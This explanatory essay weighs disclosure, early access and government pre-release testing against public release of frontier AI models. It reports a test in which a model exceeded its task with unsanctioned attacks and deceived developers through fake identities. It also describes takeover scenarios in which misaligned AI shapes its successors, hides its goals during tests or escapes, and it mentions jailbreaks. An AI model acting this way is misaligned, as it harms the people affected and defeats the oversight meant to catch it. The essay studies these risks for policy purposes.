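# Disclosure and early access as substitutes for public release of AI models

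## How a new AI model reaches the public, and what society gains when it does

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and a handful of companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of them. Each company uses a new model internally first. Outsiders get it weeks or months later, if at all, and sometimes in a weakened version. In the meantime, the company can warn people through disclosure, which means telling a government or the public what the model can do, or through early access, which means letting selected outsiders use the model before everyone else. Some people see these as substitutes for public release, which means making a model available to anyone who signs up or pays. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, goes further, because anyone can then copy and run it. Whether disclosure and early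 access can replace public release depends on what release does for society and on who knows about a model at each point before it.

### From training to release

A model is first trained, through a long computation on large clusters of chips that sets its weights. Outsiders have only indirect signs of the model at this stage. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that reports of computing use and a register of large training runs could show in advance where new capabilities are likely to appear. Information also spreads informally. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, the safety researcher Buck describes learning about one AI company from friends who work at another.

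Once the model is trained, the company opens it to its own staff. This stage is internal deployment, in which the company uses the model before, or without, giving outsiders access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, covering systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that wording because a model already on public sale can still do privileged work inside the company, and proposes calling models the public cannot use "unreleased models". That objection is fair if the concern is how much autonomy a company gives its AI, but the period of exclusive use is what matters for judging what outsiders are missing.

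During that period the staff get the model ready for customers. According to *Under the Radar*, a policy paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative US think tank, they train it to refuse harmful requests, build infrastructure to make it cheaper to run and improve it on important tasks. They also use it themselves, mainly for research on the next model. Some may work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with every request because it hasn't been trained to refuse harmful ones. Almost nobody outside the company knows what the model can do, but it can still affect outsiders. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models.

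Government testing may come next. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement under which officials can test a model for up to 30 days before the company passes it to other trusted partners. The order applies to "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was already working with companies to evaluate models for national security risks before release. By the end of this stage, some officials know about the model, but the America First Policy Institute points out that the order's testing framework covers only models that a company plans to deploy externally.

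Trusted-partner access extends a model to selected organisations, usually so that they can repair their own systems first. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme does this for security teams, and Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners without releasing it to the public. A student, a small business or a hostile journalist can try the model only once it is public.

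Real models do not always follow this order. The public can learn about a model well before getting access to it, and disclosure has its effect in that interval. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. Until the release, anyone could read about o3, but hardly anyone could use it.

### How far ahead the internal models are

The internal-public gap is the difference between a company's best internal model and its best public one. One can measure it as a delay or as a difference in capability, and the two measures can diverge.

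The most direct estimate of the lead in months comes from the America First Policy Institute, which puts undisclosed models at the top companies about two months ahead of the public frontier as of early 2026. It does not show how it arrived at this figure, so the estimate is uncertain. Buck guesses that a job inside an AI company is worth as much as being able to see 2.5 months into the future. His guess covers everything an insider learns that bears on safety, including how companies train their models and how colleagues react to bad news, so it does little to confirm the institute's estimate. On capabilities alone, he thought that staff had little head start by then, because competition was pushing companies to release quickly.

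The time between developing a model and releasing it varies a good deal. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, or about seven counting from the end of its first and largest phase of training. The company held back Voice Engine, its voice-cloning system, for more than a year. It kept o1, the first reasoning model, secret for about ten months by Buck's count.

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with a chart of the company's internal and public models. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, used the chart to calculate the daily capability gap between them from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on AECI, an index of model capability, or 5.4 points if one counts the weeks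 in which Anthropic had to withdraw its public model Fable 5 under US export controls. The chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so the gap was larger for any smaller group with earlier access. Index points do not convert neatly into months, and these figures cover only one company.

Outsiders can check little of the evidence behind that study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

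The results METR could publish include a finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If capabilities advance in step with that pace, a two-month delay in release now keeps as much progress from the public as a four-month delay did in 2025, so a company could leave the public further behind without changing its release schedule.

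By late November, people outside the companies could see the difference between released and unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills about the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Her sources described these models as far more powerful than anything on sale, but did not say by how much.

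Releasing a model may not close the gap between the public and insiders. Fable 5 was a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research, so the public still lacked some of what insiders had after its release. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, expected this to become normal, with companies keeping their largest models and selling cheaper ones distilled from them (trained on their outputs). Comparing only release dates would leave out this difference in abilities.

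### Why companies go first, and why the gap may grow

Part of the delay before a model's public release comes from the work of preparing it. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who wants companies to release models sooner, lists building classifiers to block misuse, designing an interface, securing the service with cloud partners, and clearing legal and communications reviews. Customers also want skills that a research team doesn't need. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) gives the example of designing PowerPoint slides, which Claude need not do well to help build the next Claude.

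The deeper reason is that the model is very valuable inside the company. Stix and colleagues observe that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labour, so a model that can do some of their work may earn more there than it would from customers. This was mostly a forecast in 2025, but by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to a company figure cited in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). Selling such a model also gives competitors the same help. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that fear of this alone could make companies reluctant to release models that speed up AI research.

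Safety concerns also delay releases, and lately more than before. Mills reports a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is true, but it leaves open what the company will do with a model it considers too dangerous to sell. Patel adds a political motive. If each release visibly threatens another group of workers, a company may prefer to keep its progress out of voters' sight.

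Other forces work against keeping models private. Companies need revenue, employees leak, and people in the industry like to boast about what their models can do. Buck expected competition to shorten delays in the near term, since OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. He said this would reverse if one company pulled clearly ahead because its own AI was speeding up its research, since that company would no longer need to release models to keep up. METR's finding shows such a speed-up at Anthropic, but not that Anthropic has pulled clearly ahead of its rivals. As long as several companies accelerate together, the pressure to release remains.

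Researchers lean towards expecting a wider gap between the models companies have and the models they release. Of the 20 participants in the interview study who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and four expected public release. With so few people, this is only a slight indication of what companies will do.

The gap matters more because internal use affects what is later released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release, because the models that staff use now help determine which products come out later and how soon.

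### What release gives society

Bernardi and colleagues gave the fullest early account of the idea that society has to adapt to AI and needs time and information to do it. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability, given how far it has spread. They trace harm along a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and then wider damage. Society can intervene at the last three links. For example, to protect against a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to its staff, an arms manufacturer can hide employees' contact details to make the attack harder to attempt (avoidance), train employees to spot the emails (defence), and plant misleading documents on its servers to make anything stolen less valuable (remedy).

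To do this for AI in general, society has to repeat a cycle of three steps: identify the risks, work out possible responses, then put the good ones into practice and check whether they work. Early information helps from the first step, because it gives people a more accurate picture of the risk and more time to act. For example, DARPA and ARPA-H, two US government research agencies, invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattacks before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely. But information alone is not enough. Society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely understood.

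Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release over quick release, because widening access gradually gives society more time to adapt. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, accepts their premise but argues that a large gap between development and release lets capabilities outrun society's ability to understand and react to them. It says release shows people what AI can do, reveals a model's true capabilities, equips more defenders and keeps power from concentrating. The adjustment of work and institutions is a fifth adaptation benefit.

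The most obvious gain from public release is awareness. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee's later remark that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. The public did not notice that model, but when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year, the reaction seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it. A comparable capability had existed for six months, but ChatGPT let anyone try it.

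Discovery means finding out what a model does, including things its makers missed. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reportedly after learning that users could "jailbreak" them, or get around their safeguards with cleverly chosen prompts. The flaw was discovered because people outside Anthropic could use the models.

Software repair is the clearest example of how a model can help defenders. A security team with a strong model can search its own code for flaws and fix them before an attacker finds them. OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders gives the teams it admits access to such a model, and public release extends that access to everyone else, including attackers.

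Society adjusts to AI when firms, schools and governments change their plans in response to what it can do. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company would hire no software engineers in 2025 because AI had made its existing ones more productive. The news was unwelcome to programmers, but a student choosing a degree could take it into account. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a major disruption of the labour market would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation, which is a reason to want such information early.

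The spread of power depends on who gets to use the strongest tools. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that productivity had risen enough for the company to move some plans forward by six months. Liberty calls this living in the future. Once Astra went on general sale, OpenAI's customers and competitors could use it too.

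The five benefits overlap. For example, a jailbreak that a user posts online is a discovery and raises awareness, and it may help attackers as much as defenders. Separating the benefits is still useful because a substitute for release could provide one but not another. Government testing, reporting laws, published reports and early access can each be judged by which of these benefits they provide when the public cannot use the model.

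Bernardi and colleagues' account of information suggests why disclosure and early access may not fully replace public release. Some of what society needs to know exists before release, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and a company can share it without releasing the model. Other information comes from use, such as which industries adopt the model, what people do with it, and what goes wrong. A few chosen partners can supply some of this, but *Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that such limited access misses most of what public release provides.

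## The case for public release

OpenAI has argued for years that releasing a model helps make AI safer. Its policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to put each system into use while it is still fairly weak, watch what happens, and apply the lessons to the next one. If OpenAI is right, a test report or a briefing to officials can't replace release, because the lessons come from use.

### Iterative deployment

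OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for a gradual transition to AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI expected such systems to speed up change everywhere. It thought a gradual transition would help people cope by letting them try the systems for themselves, letting the economy adjust and giving governments time to regulate. It also distrusted planning without experience of using the systems, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. OpenAI hoped to avoid having only "one shot to get it right" by deploying weaker versions first.

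OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) ties release policy to a view of how AI improves. In what the company calls a discontinuous world, AI suddenly goes from solving toy problems to changing the world, and people can only prepare by practising on weak systems, treating them with more caution than they seem to need. In a continuous world, each system is a modest improvement on the last, so lessons from one apply to the next. OpenAI now believes the world is continuous, and that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

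This argument holds only if the steps are small for the public as well as for the company. If OpenAI releases only every third model, the public sees a jump even when progress inside the company is smooth. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has a reason to worry about the gap between OpenAI's internal and public models.

*AI progress and recommendations* (OpenAI, 2025) compares access to advanced AI with access to electricity or clean water. It also recommends measuring AI's effects as they happen, because effects on jobs in particular have been hard to predict. But it calls the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense". Years after ChatGPT came out, most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. Many people don't take the chance that release gives them to find out what a model can do.

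OpenAI also argues, in *Built for broad benefit*, that a good future cannot be one in which a few institutions control most of the capability. This is the company's hardest argument for a substitute to meet, because reading a report about a powerful model does not give anyone a share of its power.

OpenAI restated the doctrine in July 2026, after limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that this "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is good evidence that use reveals what tests miss, but poor evidence that the use has to be public, since OpenAI found these failures without releasing the model.

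OpenAI has never promised to release everything. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment, such as helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. In 2025 it added that it might limit a risky model to trusted users, or release technologies the model had developed rather than the model itself. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI also says it wants public institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and keep policymakers informed. So even the best-known advocate of release wants disclosure alongside it, and might fall back on early access if release became too dangerous.

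OpenAI has a financial interest in the theory that selling access to its models makes the world safer. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out how well the theory fits the company's commercial strategy. That doesn't make the theory wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people who don't sell access to models.

### The dispute over GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model much larger and more capable than its predecessor. It published only a small version at first, saying it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It then released more capable versions in stages. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* studies this staged release as one of several attempts by AI researchers to control how they share their work.

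OpenAI's 2025 statement presents its caution in releasing GPT-2 as sensible only if AI progress is discontinuous. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, praised most of the statement but objected to that part. Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that the company was rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". According to The Decoder, he argued that the gradual release was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed the caution, given what people knew at the time.

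The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the episode in much the same way in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He recalls that critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the full model openly and at once. OpenAI could not have taken the weights back after publishing them, so a staged release let it test whether GPT-2 was harmful while it could still stop. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI could not have known that beforehand. He supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but only if companies use it partly to work out when to stop.

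Brundage seems right about the history. Releasing a small model, watching what people do with it and then releasing a larger one is what OpenAI's doctrine recommends. But if staged release counts as iterative deployment, the doctrine leaves open how long a stage may last. A company could withhold its best model for a year and still call this one stage of a gradual release.

The dispute resumed in 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus noted that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement had gone on to Anthropic, and accused them of repeating "scare, hype, release". Critics have thus found commercial motives both in releasing models and in withholding them. Marcus's suspicion is a problem for the idea that disclosure can replace release, because when a company announces a dangerous model but keeps it private, the public has to trust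 a description that it could check if the model were released.

### Why holding back the public version may miss the danger

The fullest argument against delaying release comes from people who do not expect AI progress to be gentle. *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared in late June 2026 on a research-notes blog of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, describes the group's research notes as a place for niche or unpolished work. The essay's text does not name its author, who thanks Miles Kodama and Ryan Greenblatt for comments, calls the views personal and says they could easily change.

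*Beware delaying public deployment* describes two dangers. An AI could take control in pursuit of goals that no human has, or on behalf of one person or a small group. The paper describes how either could happen as a loop. A company uses an AI internally for AI research, and the AI helps build a more capable successor, which the company then releases. If the successor has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it for AI research too, and the loop repeats.

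Although the catastrophe in this account follows a release, the author thinks that testing each model first and holding back any that fail would come too late, because a successor model's goals depend on the AI that built it. Suppose a company hands all its AI research to a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. That AI can then shape every model that follows. The company's decisive mistake was putting the earlier model in charge of research, and delaying the release of a later one doesn't undo it.

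In the scenario *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December Agent-5 is superintelligent, and company and government leaders defer to it, but humanity doesn't die until 2030. Lifland told AXRP that the point of no return comes around the end of 2027, and that the AI spends the next two years building the factories and power plants it needs to manage without people. A government that waited for a public disaster would act about two years too late. The scenario is fiction, so it can't show that events are likely to go this way, but it does show how far visible harm could lag behind the decision that caused it.

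The author expects that a company would fail if it tried never to release a model capable of taking over. Withholding the model would help in theory, since taking over from inside a company requires more ability than taking over after release. But the model might behave well in tests to hide its goals, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to keep it private. Rivalry between companies or countries would create pressure to release something so useful. The model might also escape, or someone might steal and release it. These reasons apply to a model that already exceeds humans at most things, so they don't show that delaying a weaker model is a mistake. The author judges such delays by weighing their benefits and drawbacks. Anthropic first used a version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and the author tentatively thinks the company should have released it soon after training, because it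 did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

The essay has two short published replies, and neither commenter defends holding models back. One reader asks why the author focuses on takeover by released models when internal ones seem much more dangerous. If that reader is right, the release date affects the risk of takeover even less than the author supposes.

Still, even if delay leaves the main danger untouched, it doesn't follow that release reduces it. Others who accept that the danger begins before release recommend different responses. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls on companies to disclose dangerous capabilities, explain how they manage the risks of internal use and protect whistleblowers. It also warns that too much openness can weaken security. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* agrees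 with OpenAI that some problems appear only in use, citing the threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users and the tricks that got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch. From this it concludes that regulation should start earlier.

### What outsiders would do with the model

Public release reduces the danger only if outsiders do something useful with the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that safety researchers could study better models and use them to automate some of their own work, that people could use AI to reason and coordinate better, and that more people would understand what was happening inside the companies. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, while the models available to the public lag by months. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that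 this secrecy contributes to the lack of effective action in the story.

Early access for chosen safety researchers, policymakers and businesses could provide some of these benefits. *Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that such access misses most of the value, on the grounds of discovery and awareness, but presents no data for this. The guess is more convincing for awareness than for research, because a few hundred well-chosen researchers could do a good deal of the safety research but could not give millions of people first-hand experience of the model.

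*The control paradox*, a forum post from mid-2026, takes the case for awareness much further. It argues that disasters are inevitable because models will keep improving and nobody is likely to solve alignment soon. Early disasters would probably do less damage because they would come from weaker models, and one or two might alert the world to the danger. The post concludes that a dangerous, misaligned model is better in public hands than driving a company's research in private, but it also says that advocating rushed deployment or weaker controls would be immoral.

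This argument depends heavily on how the public reacts. The harm from releasing a dangerous model would be direct, while the benefit would come only if frightened people pushed companies and governments in a useful direction. *The control paradox* admits that its argument depends on this and calls the assumption "somewhat dubious". The AI Futures essay relies on a weaker version of the assumption. It proposes releasing models that don't yet threaten catastrophe, so much less would be lost if the public response were disappointing.

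### Misuse

The most immediate objection to release is that it helps criminals as well as everyone else. Anthropic acted on this worry in April 2026. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, recounts that the company published a 244-page account of Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Mythos was so good at finding ways to attack computer systems that Anthropic judged a broad release irresponsible. Instead, the company gave selected partners early access through Project Glasswing, which was meant to let defenders get ahead before less careful developers had a similar model.

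*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the effect of delay depends on the time span. In the short run, holding back the first models with a real chance of enabling a catastrophe probably reduces the risk. Over roughly one to five years the effect is unclear, because successive releases teach people about the dangers and let more defenders prepare. Over longer periods delay is likely to do harm, though the paper doesn't present this as conclusive. By then the worst weapons may be invented by superintelligent AI, and protection against them would depend less on particular defences built today than on how well society had handled the AI transition as a whole.

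The balance also varies with the type of attack. Attackers probably have a larger advantage over defenders in biology than in computer security. But a company can train a model to refuse dangerous biology requests without depriving defenders of much. Refusals hinder defenders more in computer security, because a security team needs many of the same skills as a hacker.

In this reply, the author concedes much of Anthropic's case. A head start for defenders is a short-term measure, and the author concludes that release is better overall unless one cares only about misuse over the coming weeks or months. The remaining disagreement is about how dangerous Mythos was. The author considers the risk of catastrophe from models at that level "quite low", but gives no estimate and cites no tests.

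The author also describes a strategy that could prevent misuse better than quick release for some years. Companies would delay every model long enough that public releases never advanced the frontier, and defenders would always have much stronger models than attackers. This would require great discipline and cost a lot of revenue. If one company then abandoned the strategy and released a far stronger model, society would face a large jump in capabilities without having adapted to the steps in between.

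Anthropic had tried a compromise before the essay came out. Zvi's *AI #172* welcomed Claude Fable 5 as a publicly available Mythos-class model with strong safeguards, although US export controls soon interrupted access. A restricted version like this can show millions of people roughly how capable the latest models are. It is less useful to a small firm that wants to find security flaws in its own software, because Anthropic had reduced the skills needed for that work.

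### Help for rivals

*Beware delaying public deployment* treats faster AI research as plausibly the biggest downside of release. Other developers can use a released model to automate their research, or train their own models on its outputs. Either way, advanced AI arrives sooner and the leading company loses some of its lead. The author currently guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this downside.

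Zvi thinks advocates of release overlook effects that don't depend on what people learn from using the model. In his view, ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of users and investment into AI, gave OpenAI more capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. He adds that a company that releases each model as soon as it is ready encourages others to do the same.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, the same group that published the essay, puts China about four to eight months behind the United States in AI capability. It estimates that China would still need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of its progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. The paper does not separate what Chinese developers learn from public models from what they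 get by other means, such as theft. But public access must account for part of that progress, so the objection is serious.

One remedy is to release a model with safeguards that block its use for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. This would deny rivals some help, but it would also hide from the public the ability that matters most in the AI Futures argument. If the decisive danger is AI that can do AI research, people who can use only a version with that ability blocked won't learn how close the danger is.

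### Delay as a first step

Some supporters of delay may care less about any particular release than about slowing AI as a whole. A government that gets used to restraining releases might later restrain internal use or training. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls it "very possible" that delay helps in this way, and says that whether it does depends on the situation. The essay asks only that people who support delay for this reason admit it, at least to themselves.

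Restricting release alone could also speed up the work that its supporters hoped to slow. *The control paradox* points out that companies have an incentive to hold models back, because a model that serves no customers leaves more computing power for their own research.

The AI Futures Project has since proposed ways to slow development directly. The proposals followed a July 2026 open letter in which, by Institute for Progress's count, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. One proposal would require companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving only 5% for making models more capable.

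Another proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* would make companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model's training ends before using it for AI research. The public would then probably have each model before the company's own researchers could use it that way, which the group calls a "negative internal-public gap". Auditors with extensive access to the companies would have to enforce either rule.

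Someone who wants to slow AI could start with measures such as limits on computing power instead of restricting release, but these are much harder to adopt. Anthropic could decide on its own to hold back Mythos, whereas limits on computing power need auditors and probably a government willing to back them. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project was still publishing proposals for such limits.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours nearly the reverse order. Bostrom (2026) models when people alive today should want superintelligence, given that they will die of other causes without it. Under many assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This supports holding back a finished system, but Bostrom doesn't use "deployment" to mean public release specifically. His pause would avoid the danger that worries the AI Futures author if it also stopped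 the company from using the system to build a better one, but not if it applied only to customers.

### The conditional conclusion, and laws tied to release

*Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against delaying public deployment "unless you also slow down AI development and internal deployment". This allows a pause that covers training, internal use and release together, but not one that keeps a model from the public while the company's research continues at full speed. For models close to automating AI research, the author suggests that companies would ideally release the model before using it for their own research, and that a model too dangerous to deploy even internally might be too dangerous to train.

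The author applies the same test to law. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect at the start of 2027) all require developers to complete assessments or publish information to release certain models. These duties make release slower or more expensive, which gives companies another reason to keep models internal. Proposals to make developers pay for serious harm could have the same effect, because an internal model rarely harms outsiders directly. The author suspects that such policies do more harm than good, but is "far from confident".

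Nobody has shown that reporting duties have caused a long delay. The delays the essay describes came from Anthropic's own caution and from government restrictions on particular models. SB 53 also requires reports on internal use, and a company can't avoid those reports by cancelling a release.

Greenblatt, who commented on the essay, had already criticised such duties in *Attaching requirements to model releases* (2025), but he expected them to have a different effect. He argued that companies are in such a hurry to release models that they would rush the paperwork and do it badly. He also feared that rules triggered by release would encourage people to think of internal use as safe. A reader of his post raised the possibility that these rules would discourage release and so make a secret intelligence explosion more likely.

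Greenblatt would prefer companies to report every quarter, whether or not they had released anything. The reports would cover an unreleased model if it was clearly more capable than the public ones and the company had used it internally for longer than a set period. This would keep the disclosure but stop penalizing release. He doesn't want to require a report before each internal deployment, because that would make the rush worse and companies would resist it. The drawback of quarterly reports is that by the time anyone reads one, staff may be using a newer model than the one it describes. Greenblatt considers this acceptable while progress is fairly slow and companies keep their safety measures strong enough for the models they might train in the next six months. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, he thinks the reports would have to come more often.

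## The case for letting governments test first

Unlike a quarterly report, pre-deployment testing gives outsiders access to the model itself. A government body or another outsider evaluates the model before release, so officials can act on the results while hardly anyone outside the company can use it. Supporters think the public can learn about the model later, as long as a few well-placed officials hear about it early and can do something useful.

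### What a government can do with a warning

The argument is clearest in computer security. Suppose a company has trained a model that finds software flaws much faster than people do. If the company releases it, attackers and defenders start searching on the same day. If officials get it first, they can search the systems that run hospitals, banks and power grids, and have the flaws repaired before attackers can use the model to find them. They can also keep the results secret until the repairs are done, whereas attackers might learn where to start from a public report on what the model can break into.

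The Trump administration has defended its testing in similar terms. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House wants American systems to be secure before companies share a new model with partners.

Testing also appeals to people who distrust regulation, because it can be voluntary. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, took up a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier. Companies would agree to share any model with materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before public release. The government would use that time to identify threats and coordinate a response through existing channels, and Congress would not have to pass a law. The institute warned against creating a regulatory choke point, which it expected later administrations to use as a political tool.

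OpenAI makes a different argument in its proposal for a federal framework (reviewed provision by provision in Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI says the federal government has resources no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence, expertise in defence against biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers. For example, a company's testers might find that a model is good at breaking into a certain kind of industrial control system, but perhaps only intelligence officials would know that a hostile state is already probing such systems.

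Khan accepts that these are real assets. But agencies would need clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form, and getting intelligence to the people who need it may be much harder than gathering it. The early history of Claude Mythos Preview supports this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) relayed April reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, was using the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal systems, reportedly had no access.

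In Section 2 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue instructions, through CISA, for defending civilian federal systems. CISA was also to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that volunteered to take part. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first.

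The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the clearinghouse could strengthen defences if its information is timely and specific enough to act on, but notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and threats could attract hackers.

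### How testing works in the United States and Britain

CAISI gets its access through voluntary agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered models for testing before release since 2024, and the James Madison Institute says many other leading developers followed in May 2026. In their agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI promised access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements made no provision for telling the public about the tests. The public learns the result of a CAISI test only if CAISI or the company chooses to describe it.

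The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, also depends on the companies' goodwill, but it publishes many of its findings. It recently tested OpenAI models with the cyber safeguards off. Testing them this way shows what someone could do with a model after bypassing its safeguards or stealing it.

UK AISI first measured hacking ability with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to break into a small program to find hidden text. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute explained that it built cyber ranges because these puzzles were limited. A cyber range is a whole simulated network, where a model has to plan an attack, chain many steps together and recover when one fails.

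The UK's AI Security Institute also tests what models do without being told to. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity test and watched whether the model went beyond the task. Other language models simulated the surroundings, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could harm a real system. In some runs it created fake identities to deceive software developers. It carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute discovered this behaviour before the model's public release, while discoveries of this kind usually come afterwards.

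Government testing gives developers a list of faults they can fix. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed this. But UK AISI could not properly check the final version, and OpenAI, which had no duty to wait, released the model anyway. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The test probably made GPT-5.5 safer, since OpenAI learned of a serious flaw before launch, but the test could not establish that the flaw was gone.

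### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 assigns the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to lead American testing. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is only consulted. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to do the work.

Officials first had to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. Because the benchmark is secret, a company cannot easily train a model to do well or badly on it, and attackers can't learn from it which abilities worry the NSA. But a company also can't work out for itself whether its next model will qualify, although officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not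 qualify.

The obvious alternative is a published threshold, such as an amount of computing power used in training. Tech Policy Press explains that computing power is easy to measure and known before training starts, but that companies can structure their work to stay below a threshold. They can also make a finished model more capable with further training that uses little computing power. Tech Policy Press recommends using any trigger, public or classified, only as a first screen, and adding fuller tests of dangerous capabilities.

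The order leaves the determination to the director of the NSA, who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials.

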